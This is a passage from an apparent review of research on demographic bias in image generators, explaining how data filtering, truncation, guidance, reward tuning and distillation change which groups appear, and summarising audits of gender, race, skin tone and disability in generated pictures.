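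### Why the shift for "a ceo" is so large

The caption counts alone can't explain what happened to the CEOs. If a collection starts with equal numbers of women and men and loses 14% of the women and 6% of the men, women's new share is

$$\frac{0.86}{0.86+0.94} \approx 47.8\%$$

Few users would notice a drop of about two percentage points. At the error rates Leu and colleagues measured, even LAION's classifier would reduce women's share only to about 45%.

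OpenAI did not publish counts for "a ceo". If women had made up 30% of those pictures before filtering, the same removal rates would have left them at about 28%. To reduce their share to 3%, the filter would have had to remove 93% of the pictures of female CEOs and only 6% of the pictures of male CEOs.

The filter may have affected businesswomen much more than women in general, and an average over all captions can hide such differences between occupations. Leu's results suggest that a woman's face can be enough to trigger a filter against sexual images, though business portraits are an unlikely target. The model may also have exaggerated a small change in its data, either during training or because of sampling settings that reduce variety. Or the company may have looked at too few pictures to measure the shift well.

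The caption counts also only approximate the share of women in the images, because a caption such as "our chief executive at her desk" contains neither "woman" nor "man". Filtering can also affect captions and faces differently. In Hong and colleagues' audit, captions with "woman" or "women" passed the CLIP filter 61% of the time, twice the overall rate, but pictures of women's faces passed less often than pictures of men's.

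### Repairing the data with weights

OpenAI explained its fix with an example in which a collection has equal numbers of cat and dog pictures. A filter removes half the cat pictures and three-quarters of the dog pictures, leaving two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. Counting every remaining dog picture twice during training restores the balance.

Real data don't come sorted into cats and dogs, so the company trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set, using equal numbers from each. It then gave each image $x$ the weight

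$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. In the example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered set and a third of the filtered set. A dog picture therefore has a 60% chance of coming from the unfiltered set and gets a weight of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A cat picture gets 0.75, so each dog again counts twice as much as each cat.

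The classifier has to be fairly crude for this to work. The filtered set is a subset of the unfiltered one, so a perfect classifier would learn the filter's rule. It would then give every surviving picture the same weight, which would correct nothing. The company used a simple classifier that responded to broad categories of image.

With the weights, the reductions of 14% and 6% shrank to 1% and −1%. A negative reduction means that the word became slightly more common than before filtering. A collection that started with equal numbers of women and men would be between 49.5% and 50.5% women. After further training with the weights, the filtered model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had shown bias. The unfiltered model still drew more male than female CEOs, which the weights were not meant to change.

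### When reweighting avoids the trade-off

A developer can keep the filter and still restore a group's share by giving its remaining pictures more weight, provided that enough harmless pictures survive and that they resemble the harmless ones the filter removed. Weighting can easily make up for a large group losing 14% of its pictures, but it can't help a group with none left. If a filter leaves only 50 of a small group's 1,000 pictures, each has to count 20 times. Learning from the same 50 pictures repeatedly could lead the model to copy them, since OpenAI found that almost all the training images that its earlier models reproduced had many near-duplicates in the data.

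Reweighting also can't restore the variety that filtering removes. If a filter removes images of women at the beach and keeps images of women in offices, reweighting can restore the proportion of women, but more of them will be in offices than before.

The classifier must also be able to detect the group from images, and sexual orientation, for example, is often not visible in a photograph. So a filter could remove many pictures with "lesbian" in the caption without the weights making up for the loss. The method needs a sample of the unfiltered data too, which a team that downloads an already filtered collection may not have.

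Some filters are meant to remove a group. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) examined models trained without pictures of children, a safeguard meant to stop them from producing abuse images. In some tests, these models generated people who looked older or more stylised. Reweighting can't restore children to the training data without weakening this safeguard.

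## How settings that improve image quality remove rare cases

A group that remains in the training data after filtering can still be missing from the generated images. Developers rarely sample directly from the distribution a model has learned, because too many of the images look flawed or ignore the prompt. They change the sampling method or train the model further, which usually makes the images less varied. Zhang and colleagues found only small shifts in diffusion models that ran without guidance, so the settings are a likely cause of larger shifts.

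### Truncation

StyleGAN, a widely used GAN for faces, first turns random numbers into an intermediate code $w$ and then turns the code into a picture. Codes close to the average code $\bar{w}$ tend to give cleaner faces, so truncation moves every code part of the way toward the average:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

At $\psi = 1$ the codes stay where they are. At $\psi = 0$ every picture shows the same average face.

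Suppose each face's code is a single number drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the 4% of faces with codes above 1.75 look like members of a rare group. Truncation at 0.5 halves every code, so a code must start above 3.5 to end above 1.75. The group's share falls from one face in 25 to about one in 4,300, although no step in the procedure refers to the group. At a milder setting of 0.75, its share is about 1%. A group with codes above 0 keeps its 50% share at every setting above zero.

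Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, measured the effect in StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of the model. They paid people to label the perceived race of 1,000 faces from FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits from the photo site Flickr. The labelers judged 69% of the faces to be white, 4% Black and 27% neither. The researchers also trained models on three sets of 12,000 faces, in which 80%, 50% or 20% were Black and the rest white. Without truncation, every model reproduced the racial mix of its training data to within the margin of error.

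Truncation reduced the share of Black faces generated by the model trained on FFHQ from 4% to 0% at a truncation level of 0.5, while the share of white faces rose. People labelled about 1,000 generated images at each level, so the true share of Black faces at 0.5 could be anything below about 1%. The researchers also used a classifier to label 10,000 images at each of eleven truncation levels. In the model trained mostly on Black faces, white faces became rarer as truncation increased.

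Truncation favours the majority group in the data because the average face resembles that group. The effect depends on how far a face is from the average, rather than on how rare it is. If the codes for people with a small mole are scattered in the same way as everyone else's, truncation should not change their share of the generated faces, however rare they are.

Developers still have a reason to use truncation, because it can make faces more convincing. Maluleke and colleagues showed people pairs of generated faces and asked which was more likely to be fake. People found the face truncated at 0.5 more convincing than the untruncated one 58.7% of the time. When the same test used pairs of real photographs, people favoured white faces over Black ones 55.2% of the time. The researchers could not tell whether this bias came from the photographs or the people judging them.

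GANs can also acquire a bias during training that is unrelated to truncation. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (Grissom, Lei and colleagues, 2024) studied the part of StyleGAN3 that learns to distinguish real pictures from generated ones. The researchers ran it on the FFHQ photographs it had trained on and ranked them by its scores for realness. Raters labelled none of the 100 highest-scoring faces as Black, while Black faces were the largest group among the 100 lowest. Rarity can't fully explain the scores, because pink hair is rare in FFHQ but appeared in many of the top images. The researchers argue that a generator trained against this network would inherit its bias. However, they didn't measure the generator's output, and the related model that Maluleke's team tested kept the proportions of its training data.

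### Guidance and the strength of an association

Maluleke's team asked whether guidance does to diffusion models what truncation does to GANs. In the usual form, called classifier-free guidance, training hides the prompt for a random share of the images, so that one network learns to estimate the noise both with and without a prompt. When the program makes a picture, it computes both estimates at every step and extrapolates from one through the other:

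$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t) + \gamma\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t)\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the unfinished picture, $c$ is the prompt and $\gamma$ is the guidance strength. At $\gamma = 1$ the program uses the estimate with the prompt. At $\gamma = 3$ it goes three times as far in the direction the prompt moves the estimate. Some papers report $\gamma - 1$ as the strength.

The formula aims at a distribution with density proportional to

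$$p(x\mid c)^{\gamma}\,p(x)^{1-\gamma} = p(x\mid c)\left[\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}\right]^{\gamma-1}$$

The factor in brackets compares how likely an image is with the prompt and without it. Guidance gives more weight to images that the prompt makes more likely and less weight to those it makes less likely.

Suppose women are 25% of the engineers a model has learned and 50% of all the people. If we treat each gender as one kind of picture, then at $\gamma = 3$ the weight for women is $0.25^3 \times 0.5^{-2} = 0.0625$ and the weight for men is $0.75^3 \times 0.5^{-2} = 1.6875$. Women's share of the generated engineers is then $0.0625/1.75$, or about 3.6%. For small groups, the result varies widely depending on how the prompt changes their share.

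| Group's share without a prompt | With the prompt, $\gamma = 1$ | With the prompt, $\gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3.6% |
| 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 4% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 4% | 12% | 59% |

Guidance does not change a group's share if that share is the same with and without the prompt, even if the group is rare. If the prompt makes a group more common, guidance can make that group appear in most of the pictures. In the last row, the prompt triples the group's share, and guidance then raises it to a majority. Girrbach and colleagues found a roughly threefold increase for people who looked Middle Eastern in pictures with crime-related captions.

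Two effects can therefore skew a set of pictures. Truncation removes rare cases, so unusual faces vanish whatever the prompt. Guidance strengthens stereotyped associations, so a group appears less often for "engineer" and more often for some other word. Women nearly disappear from the engineers in this calculation, although they are not rare. More photographs of a small group might protect it from truncation, but they would not help against guidance if they carried the same associations.

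Real guided sampling does not draw exactly from this density. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program applies the formula to noisy pictures at every step, but combining two noisy distributions does not give a noisy version of the combined distribution. The paper cites a 2024 analysis by Bradley and Nakkiran in which two standard samplers produced different distributions under guidance, and neither matched the density above. The table therefore shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

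### What the theory predicts for a minority

Mathematicians study guidance on simple distributions for which they can work out the answer. They usually use a Gaussian mixture, a set of bell-shaped clumps of points, each representing one kind of picture.

*Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models each prompt as a single clump of data. It proves that if a guided and an unguided run start at the same point, a classifier gives the guided result at least as high a probability of fitting the prompt as the unguided one. That probability approaches 1 as guidance grows. The proof requires either two clumps or several whose centres lie in nearly unrelated directions. The paper also proves that, with a sampler that adds no fresh randomness, guidance never increases the entropy of the results, a standard measure of how widely they spread.

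When Wu and colleagues placed three clumps in a line and guided samples toward the middle one, strong guidance with coarse steps split the middle clump in two and pushed the halves toward its neighbours. A prompt for something intermediate could therefore produce pictures of the extremes. But the theory allows only one clump per prompt, so it can't describe a minority within a prompt, such as women among engineers.

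*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) treats the images that fit a prompt as several groups of different sizes and divides image generation into three stages. While the picture is still mostly noise, the network can estimate only a weighted average of all the images that fit the prompt. If 75% of the engineers are men, that average is closer to the images of men, and guidance pulls the unfinished picture toward the average faster and further than the prompt alone would.

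In the middle stage the clumps separate, and each unfinished picture moves toward one of them. Jin and colleagues prove that, for two clumps, every picture in a certain region still reaches the smaller one, and that this region is the same at every guidance strength. The smaller clump loses samples because the early stage has already moved most of them elsewhere. In the last stage, guidance pulls pictures within the same clump closer together, making their details more alike.

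The experiments support this account, although none of them counted people. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong guidance in the early steps produced mostly rooms with large windows and cool colours, while weak early guidance produced more varied layouts. To test the last stage, Jin and colleagues started several runs from the same noise, made small random changes partway through, and finished them with weak or strong guidance. The average squared difference between the resulting pictures was 0.0103 with weak guidance and 0.0025 with strong guidance.

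A guidance schedule that is weak at the start, strong in the middle and weak at the end improved FID from 39.0 to 30.3 at a guidance strength of 9 with ten steps. The paper's diversity score is less convincing because one table marks higher scores as better and another marks lower ones. With ordinary guidance, the score was also almost the same at strength 3 (1.07) as at strength 9 (1.08).

This theory conflicts with the table above when a group has a 4% share both with and without the prompt. In the table, the group keeps its 4%, but according to Jin and colleagues it should shrink simply because it is small. The results differ because the table assumes that the network's estimate without a prompt reflects the true share of every group. Jin and colleagues instead assume a single bell curve with no groups in it, so nothing cancels the pull toward the majority.

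Pfrommer and colleagues argue that the single bell curve is closer to practice, because diffusion models make much worse pictures without a prompt than with one. They solve this case exactly, also assuming that all the clumps have the same shape and lie equally far from the centre. In their solution, guided sampling would preserve each clump's share if the starting noise were wider by a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma}$. The program starts from ordinary noise, which is too concentrated around zero, so it produces too few outlying results.

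This is very close to truncation. Pfrommer and colleagues work out the one-dimensional case for two clumps of equal size, but the same argument covers unequal ones. If the clumps are well separated, a group with share $s$ under the prompt ends up with

$$s_\gamma = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\gamma}\;\Phi^{-1}(s)\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. In the single-number example, truncation with $\psi = 1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ has exactly the same effect. At $\gamma = 3$, a 25% share falls to about 12%, a much smaller drop than the fall to 3.6% in the earlier calculation. A 4% share falls to about 0.12%, where the earlier calculation left it unchanged.

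Guidance can strengthen associations, and it may also remove rare cases, depending on how well the network distinguishes groups when it has no prompt. An auditor could test this by measuring a group's share of the images generated with no prompt, with the prompt at $\gamma = 1$, and with the prompt under stronger guidance. If the group's share is the same in the first two sets but smaller in the third, its association with the prompt cannot explain the loss.

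Guidance doesn't always favour the majority. In Pfrommer's theory, guided images cluster around the picture that the sampler would make if it started from a grid of zeros instead of random noise, and that picture need not belong to the largest group. The researchers tested this on FLUX.2 Klein, a recent image model, with prompts that produced two versions of a scene about equally often, such as an animal facing left or right. They approximated the zero-noise picture by removing the coarse structure from the starting noise. As guidance increased, the version in that picture became more common, although it had no clear lead at first. Their main chart shows only the five prompts with the largest increases, so the typical effect is smaller. The tests also covered poses and colours, not people's gender or race.

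They also prove a limit on how tightly guidance can concentrate the results, and some variety remained even at $\gamma = 12$. But the limit does not protect a small group. In the two-group formula, guidance of that strength reduces a 25% share to about 1%.

### Bias above and below the level in the data

Roos and colleagues tested the settings directly by training diffusion models on data with a known bias, then changing only how the program drew its samples. Some models learned handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with a colour assigned to each digit. In one set, 90% of the digits appeared on their assigned colour. The test was clean because the researchers chose the level of bias and could read the colour straight from the picture, without a classifier to guess gender or race.

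Bias rose with guidance. With weak guidance and few steps, digits had their assigned colour less often than in the training data, and with strong guidance they had it more often. More steps also increased bias when the sampler added fresh noise along the way. The same trained model could therefore reduce or amplify the bias in its data, so a claim that a model "amplifies bias" is incomplete without the settings.

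The team found the same rise with guidance on BFFHQ, a set of faces in which 95% of the people labelled young are women and 95% of those labelled old are men. The 95% figure comes from the paper's text and dataset description, but one chart caption gives 99.5%. If the caption were right, the model would need a stronger bias before it counted as amplification. Women and men are both common in these pictures, but guidance makes unusual pairings of age and gender, such as an old woman, rarer.

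Roos and colleagues tested a commercial-scale model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", varying only the number of steps, from 6 to 250. As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3%. Few users would connect this roughly fourfold difference with a speed setting. The team did not estimate the share of women among lawyers in the training data, so the result shows that the bias changed, but not that the model amplified it.

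The smallest sample contained 673 faces, enough to rule out chance as an explanation for a difference this large. Labelling errors are a more serious worry. A vision-language model labelled gender, and pictures made in very few steps are rougher. If the labelling model mistook a few more men for women in those pictures, the apparent share of women would rise.

Roos and colleagues suggest that large steps introduce numerical errors early in the process, which divert some pictures from the most typical result. They also found that fresh noise affected the bias only if the sampler added it during a middle part of the process. This fits the theory that a picture's main attributes settle at a particular stage. As steps increased, the quality score for the lawyer pictures soon stopped improving, but the share of men kept rising, so a developer could use fewer steps to reduce the bias and lose little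 quality.

The choice of quality measure affects how much guidance developers use. FID is best at low guidance, as Pfrommer's team notes, but the Inception Score, which depends more on how good each picture looks, keeps improving as guidance increases. A developer who judges pictures one at a time therefore has an incentive to turn guidance up, although some researchers have built samplers that deliberately produce rare images.

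Auditors therefore need to test more than one setting. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a direct audit needs a complete run for every combination of prompt, guidance strength and starting noise. An audit that needs 290,000 images at one guidance strength would need more than a million at four.

### Tuning a model toward what people prefer

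Many developers also adjust their models with a reward model, a program that predicts which pictures people will like. It usually learns from human choices between generated images. Developers can use its scores to retrain the generator, improve the starting noise for a single picture, or pick the best of several results.

A slight preference among the people who make those choices has little effect on a single selection. If they choose a majority face over one from the 4% group 55% of the time, keeping the better of two pictures lowers the group's share to about 3.6%. Optimisation has a much larger effect because it repeatedly changes the picture to raise the score.

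In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) started with generated pictures of people from particular groups, paired them with prompts that did not mention race or gender, and repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise a reward model's score. After optimisation with either of two popular reward models, ImageReward and HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures of Black people as White. Optimising for ImageReward also changed the label from female to male for more than 39% of the pictures initially labelled female.

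Optimising for a third reward model, PickScore, also made images more sexualised. When prompts specified the person's race and gender, the share of pictures flagged as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. A count of faces would miss this change because the group still appears but is portrayed worse.

To find the cause, the researchers then compared the scores of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward generally scored pictures of White people highest. For pictures of people at work, the scores also tracked women's share of each occupation in US labour statistics. A reward model can therefore strengthen an occupational stereotype even when the pictures are equally sharp and match the prompt equally well.

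This is strong evidence of the direction in which these rewards shift images, but it does not show how much they shift the output of an ordinary tuned model. Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised individual images from three fast generators without changing the networks. Retraining a network on many prompts could have a smaller or larger effect.

The choice of reward model also affects gender bias. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), which studies the tuning of video generators, compared several image reward models with a CLIP baseline. With HPS version 2.0, the average score on a measure of gender bias moved from −0.07 to 0.60, a large and statistically significant change. Neither HPS version 2.1 nor PickScore changed the average significantly, but the HPS 2.0 result means developers can't assume that preference tuning will leave gender bias unchanged.

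### Faster models

An ordinary diffusion model may need dozens of steps to make one picture. Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate this slower "teacher" in as few as one to eight steps. This differs from running an ordinary model for fewer steps, as Roos's team did, because the student is a new network with its own tendencies.

Distillation often reduces variety, which *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) treats as a known drawback of the method. The typical symptom is that a user who enters the same prompt several times gets nearly the same picture, even though each run starts from different noise. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) distinguishes this from mode dropping across a whole dataset. A distilled model may still draw a woman engineer when the prompt asks for one, yet never draw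 one for "an engineer".

Distilled models seem to lose variety partly because of their first step. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that these models appear to fix the structure of a picture almost immediately, while their slower teacher models develop it over many steps. Using the teacher for only the first step brings back much of the lost variety. If the layout of a scene and the apparent gender of the person in it both settle early, a distilled model has very little opportunity to depart from the typical case.

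Distillation pushes different models in different directions. In *DefaultShift*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 fast models with the slower ones they replace. They asked for 48 kinds of object, such as a car, without specifying a colour, and generated 64 pictures for each version of the prompt. They measured the fraction of pictures that would have to change colour to restore the slower model's mix, minus the fraction expected by chance.

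The result ranged from 5.4% for the LCM method to 30.3% for NitroFusion, and was 25.4% for SDXL Turbo, a popular fast model. Turbo produced fewer grey objects and more in warm colours, while a fast version of FLUX did the opposite. Standard scores for quality, human preference and variety explained less than 5% of the differences between objects, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss most of the change.

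Backgrounds shifted less than colours. By the same measure, Yin and colleagues found that 10% of Turbo's pictures would need a different background to match the slower model, compared with about 3% for LCM and another method, Lightning. These figures are for objects, so they don't measure how far distillation shifts the gender or race of people. They also compare each fast model with a slower one, which may itself be skewed, rather than with the training data.

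A student model can also inherit bias that guidance introduced in its teacher's outputs. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that developers routinely distil the guided sampler into a single network that reproduces its results. The student therefore learns any skew that guidance added, and an auditor who has only the student may have no setting that removes it.

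## Who appears when the prompt does not say

Like most users, auditors often can't see an image generator's training data or change its sampling settings, so they send the released system many prompts and count who appears. In 2023, audits by Bianchi and colleagues and by Luccioni and colleagues showed that popular generators favoured white people and gender stereotypes when the prompt didn't specify whom to show. Later audits point to four ways a model can leave out or misrepresent a group. It may never show the group, show it only when the prompt names it, show it mainly in poor or unflattering settings, or draw it badly even when the prompt names it.

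### Groups that never appear

For some prompts, none of the generated pictures show a given group, though no number of pictures can prove that a model never draws it. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) registered their hypotheses in advance and generated 1,344 portraits with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). For one part of the study, they asked each system for 64 portraits of a "person", 64 of a "warm person" and 64 of a "competent person". They labelled gender by eye, which avoided classifier errors. The table gives the percentage of women.

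| Prompt | DALL·E 3 | Midjourney | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 48.4% | 84.4% | 87.5% |
| Warm person | 45.3% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Competent person | 28.1% | 42.2% | 0% |

SDXL drew women in seven of every eight pictures of a "person" and in no picture of a "competent person". With only 64 pictures of a "competent person", the true share of women could be as high as about 5%. The researchers collected the pictures in two halves, four weeks apart, so a temporary glitch is unlikely to explain the result. They had expected more men than women for "person", as in earlier studies of occupations, but across the three systems 73% of the people were women.

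Image generators can also leave out groups within a category that the prompt names. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium for *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*. Each prompt named a gender and one of three races, and most added a trait such as "trustworthy" or "unhappy". A third of the prompts asked for an Asian person. In the resulting images, the researchers saw only faces that seemed Chinese, Korean or Japanese, and none that seemed South Asian, Southeast Asian, Central Asian or Middle Eastern. They judged this by eye and published no counts, so they may have missed rare exceptions.

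### Groups that appear only when the prompt names them

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested four plain prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 each made 1,600 pictures. A face-analysis program labelled 96.4% of the people as white. It found no Black or Asian people in Google's pictures, which puts each group's true share below about 0.2% if the labels are right. In OpenAI's pictures, it labelled 38 people as Black, 6 as Asian and none as Middle Eastern.

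The two models had opposite gender defaults. Women made up 94% of the people in Google's pictures, and men made up 71% of those in OpenAI's. Small changes in wording also had a large effect on OpenAI's pictures, which showed 99% men for "a human being" but 72.5% women for "someone".

The labels came from a program called DeepFace, which Doh and colleagues tested on faces they had generated themselves. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces generated from prompts that named no trait, DeepFace labelled every man correctly but only 76.5% of the women. If it makes the same errors on OpenAI's pictures, correcting for them lowers the men's share from 71% to about 62%. These errors can't explain Google's result, because they would reduce the number of women counted.

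Naming a job in the prompt can change how often women appear. DALL·E 3 drew nearly as many women as men when Weinmann and colleagues asked for a "person". *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared pictures of people at work with Finnish employment statistics. For gender-balanced occupations, women appeared in 3.2% of the pictures from DALL·E 3 and 48.4% of those from a rival system, Ideogram. Even for jobs in which more than 90% of workers are women, DALL·E 3 drew women less than half the time.

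A prompt can also hint at a group without naming it. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, chosen because each is common among one of the US census racial groups. They made 100 pictures per prompt with each of three fast, cheap models: Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell.

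All three models generally showed fewer Black people than expected from the census. Imagen had the largest shortfall, with Black people in only 172 of its roughly 15,000 pictures. It fell below the census share for every prompt where that share was above 5%, and fell furthest below for surnames and places where more than 40% of people are Black. For "a person from Baltimore", it drew far too many white people. In every model, surnames closely tied to one national origin, such as Chen, Kim and Schmidt, gave results close to the census, but the surname Charles, which many Black Americans have, did not. A hint in the prompt therefore seems to bring results close to the census only when it is nearly as specific as naming the group.

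### Groups that appear mainly in poor or unflattering settings

Google's model can draw people with dark skin without being told to. In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GPT-5 Image Mini and Grok 2 Image for identity-card portraits of people in 210 occupations, described as "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". They repeated each request in a stricter version specifying no makeup, a neutral expression and a plain background, and obtained 2,515 usable pictures in total.

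A vision-language model then rated each person on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 for the lightest skin to 10 for the darkest. The table gives the percentage of people rated 6 or above.

| Generator | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 2.1% | 40.3% |
| Grok 2 Image | 8.6% | 35.0% |
| All three | 3.6% | 30.6% |

Dark skin was more than eight times as common in the low-income portraits, although the occupations were the same. The stricter prompts reduced the difference only slightly. Most people in the low-income portraits still had light skin, so the models seem both to default to light skin and to associate dark skin with poverty. The study does not show how strong the default is, because no one knows the accurate mix of skin tones for these 210 jobs, some of which had local titles from Asia and Africa.

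The rating model was off by an average of 0.93 steps when Maurya and colleagues tested it on photographs of real people. Random errors of that size largely average out over hundreds of portraits. A systematic error would matter more, such as rating the same skin as darker when the person wears shabby clothes.

Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, found a similar association by measuring skin colour directly. They used three versions of Stable Diffusion to make 50 pictures for each of 93 stigmatized identities, such as having psoriasis, being homeless or being Muslim. On a lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), the skin in SDXL's pictures of "a person" averaged 58. For people described as working class or poor it averaged 38, darker than for any of the broad categories of stigma in the study.

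Flattering words have the opposite effect. In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) reported that 79% of the people Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew for "an attractive person" were white, compared with 95% for SDXL and 100% for PixArt-Σ, a model trained on much less data. At least 99% of the people each model drew were young.

### Groups drawn badly even when named

When a prompt mentions disability without saying which kind, image generators can default to mobility impairment. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, asked SDXL and DALL·E 3 for 100 photos each of "a person with a disability", a person with mobility impairment, a blind person and a deaf person. They used CLIP to score how similar the general pictures were to each specific set, with 1 as the maximum. SDXL's general pictures scored 0.90 against mobility impairment,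 0.81 against blindness and 0.82 against deafness. DALL·E 3's also scored highest against mobility impairment, but by less, at 0.84, 0.80 and 0.79.

These scores also reflect backgrounds and lighting, and they are not counts of wheelchairs or white canes. The researchers left out chronic illness and other conditions with no visible signs, which a still picture may not be able to show without relying on a stereotype. Every prompt mentioned a disability, so the study doesn't show how often disabled people appear when a user asks only for "a person".

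Tian and colleagues then examined how the models portrayed people with depression, anxiety disorders and bipolar disorder. Software described the overall mood as negative in 99% of SDXL's pictures of these people, compared with 34% of its pictures of people with physical or sensory disabilities. The figures for DALL·E 3 were 88% and 63%. Shown one SDXL picture from each group, human raters chose the one depicting a mental disorder as more negative in 46 of 48 comparisons. But they disagreed with the software about which model was more negative, choosing DALL·E 3 in 66 of 93 comparisons. The evidence is therefore stronger for the contrast between types of disability than for any ranking of the two models.

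Members of a named group can also look too much alike. In all three models they studied, Mucher and colleagues found that pictures of Black people resembled one another more than pictures of other racial groups did. In Imagen's pictures, faces with the darkest skin were especially similar, though there were only 40 of them.

Wilson and colleagues measured variety in skin tone on a scale where people can barely see differences below 5. For about 65% of SDXL's pictures of stigmatized people, the variety was lower than in its pictures of "a person". But the averages were close, at 4.56 for the stigmatized identities and 4.79 for "a person". Both averages were around 8 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model, so skin tones had become more uniform for everyone and only slightly more so for stigmatized groups.

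Some errors appear only with certain combinations of traits. The models that Luo and colleagues tested could draw a white husband with an East Asian wife but failed to draw an East Asian husband with a white wife. Naming one trait can also change another that the prompt leaves open. When the researchers asked SDXL Turbo for a tennis player, 51% of the people it drew were women, but the figure fell to 22% when they asked for a South Asian tennis player.

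An image can show the right person but a shallow version of their culture. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) had an editing model repeatedly adapt a picture of a traditional wedding to one of six countries, including Kenya, India and Korea. The edits tended to change colours and ornaments more than the setting or period.

Portraits of women also followed old conventions. When Weinmann and colleagues asked for a "man" or a "woman", the women's faces filled less of the frame on average than the men's, and their heads tilted more (7.7 degrees compared with 5.6). In the two systems that usually drew people smiling, women smiled more broadly. These patterns are not inevitable, since SDXL showed no difference in how much of the frame the face filled and Midjourney showed no reliable difference in head tilt.

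### Too few pictures or the wrong associations

A model might leave out a minority because it was trained on too few pictures of the group, or because it learned to associate the group with certain words. Luo and colleagues built a test, BiasIG, to distinguish these causes. They argue that a shortage of pictures alone would make a model underrepresent a minority whatever the prompt. If the group's share falls for "a rich person" and rises for "a poor person", the model must have learned an association.

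BiasIG contains 47,040 prompts, among them opposites such as "rich" and "poor". Let $p$ be a group's share of the pictures for the flattering prompt and $q$ its share for the unflattering one, and let $p^*$ and $q^*$ be the real-world shares. Each pair of prompts gets a weight

$$\alpha = k\left[(p-p^*)^2 + (q-q^*)^2\right]$$

where $k$ sets the importance of the trait, which can be sex, race or age. The overall score starts at 50 on a scale of 100. It rises by the weight when the two errors go in opposite directions, which the researchers call discrimination, and falls by the weight when both go in the same direction, which they call ignorance. All eight models scored between 62.5 and 65.7.

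These scores are good evidence against scarcity as the only cause, but they don't rule it out as a partial one. A score above 50 means errors in opposite directions outweigh errors in the same direction, but many same-direction errors may remain. The score also combines race with sex and age, and women are not scarce in the way a small ethnic group is.

The rule for sorting errors can also mislead, as with the group that makes up 15% of the population and 4% of the training images.

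| What the model has learned | Flattering prompt | Unflattering prompt | BiasIG's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity only | 4% | 4% | Ignorance |
| Scarcity and an association | 2% | 8% | Ignorance |
| Scarcity and a stronger association | 1% | 16% | Discrimination |

In the second row, the group's share quadruples when the prompt changes from flattering to unflattering, yet the test classifies the result as ignorance because both figures are below 15%. In the third row, the test counts the whole error as discrimination. Nearly all of that error is the 14-point shortfall for the flattering prompt, but scarcity alone would have produced 11 of those points.

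Luo and colleagues offer PixArt-Σ as further evidence. Of the eight models, it matched real-world shares worst, but its discrimination score was similar to the others', so they conclude that associations do not depend on the amount of data. However, a group can make up 4% of a collection of any size, so the amount of data is a poor guide to the group's share of it. The researchers themselves suggest that a lack of photographs of South Asian sportswomen caused the result for tennis players.

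The two causes are closely connected. A model may associate wealth with white people because few of its training pictures show wealthy Black people, even if Black people are common in the data overall. More photographs of a group would therefore address both causes only if they included the missing combinations.

Simpler comparisons are clearer evidence of association than the BiasIG score. When Weinmann and colleagues added the word "competent", the share of women in SDXL's images fell from 87.5% to zero. The model drew mostly women by default, so a shortage of images of women to learn from does not explain the drop. In Maurya and colleagues' portraits, changing only the family income raised Gemini's share of dark-skinned people from zero to 16%.

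The near-absence of Black and Asian people in response to "a person" is harder to interpret, because an audit of the outputs can't separate two possible explanations. They may be scarce in the training data, or the cause may be how the images are captioned. People tend to mention a trait in a caption when they find it unexpected, as Seshadri and colleagues found with female mechanics. If captions state race mostly for people who aren't white, a model will link the word "person" on its own to white people, even when its data contain many others.

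### Whether newer models do better

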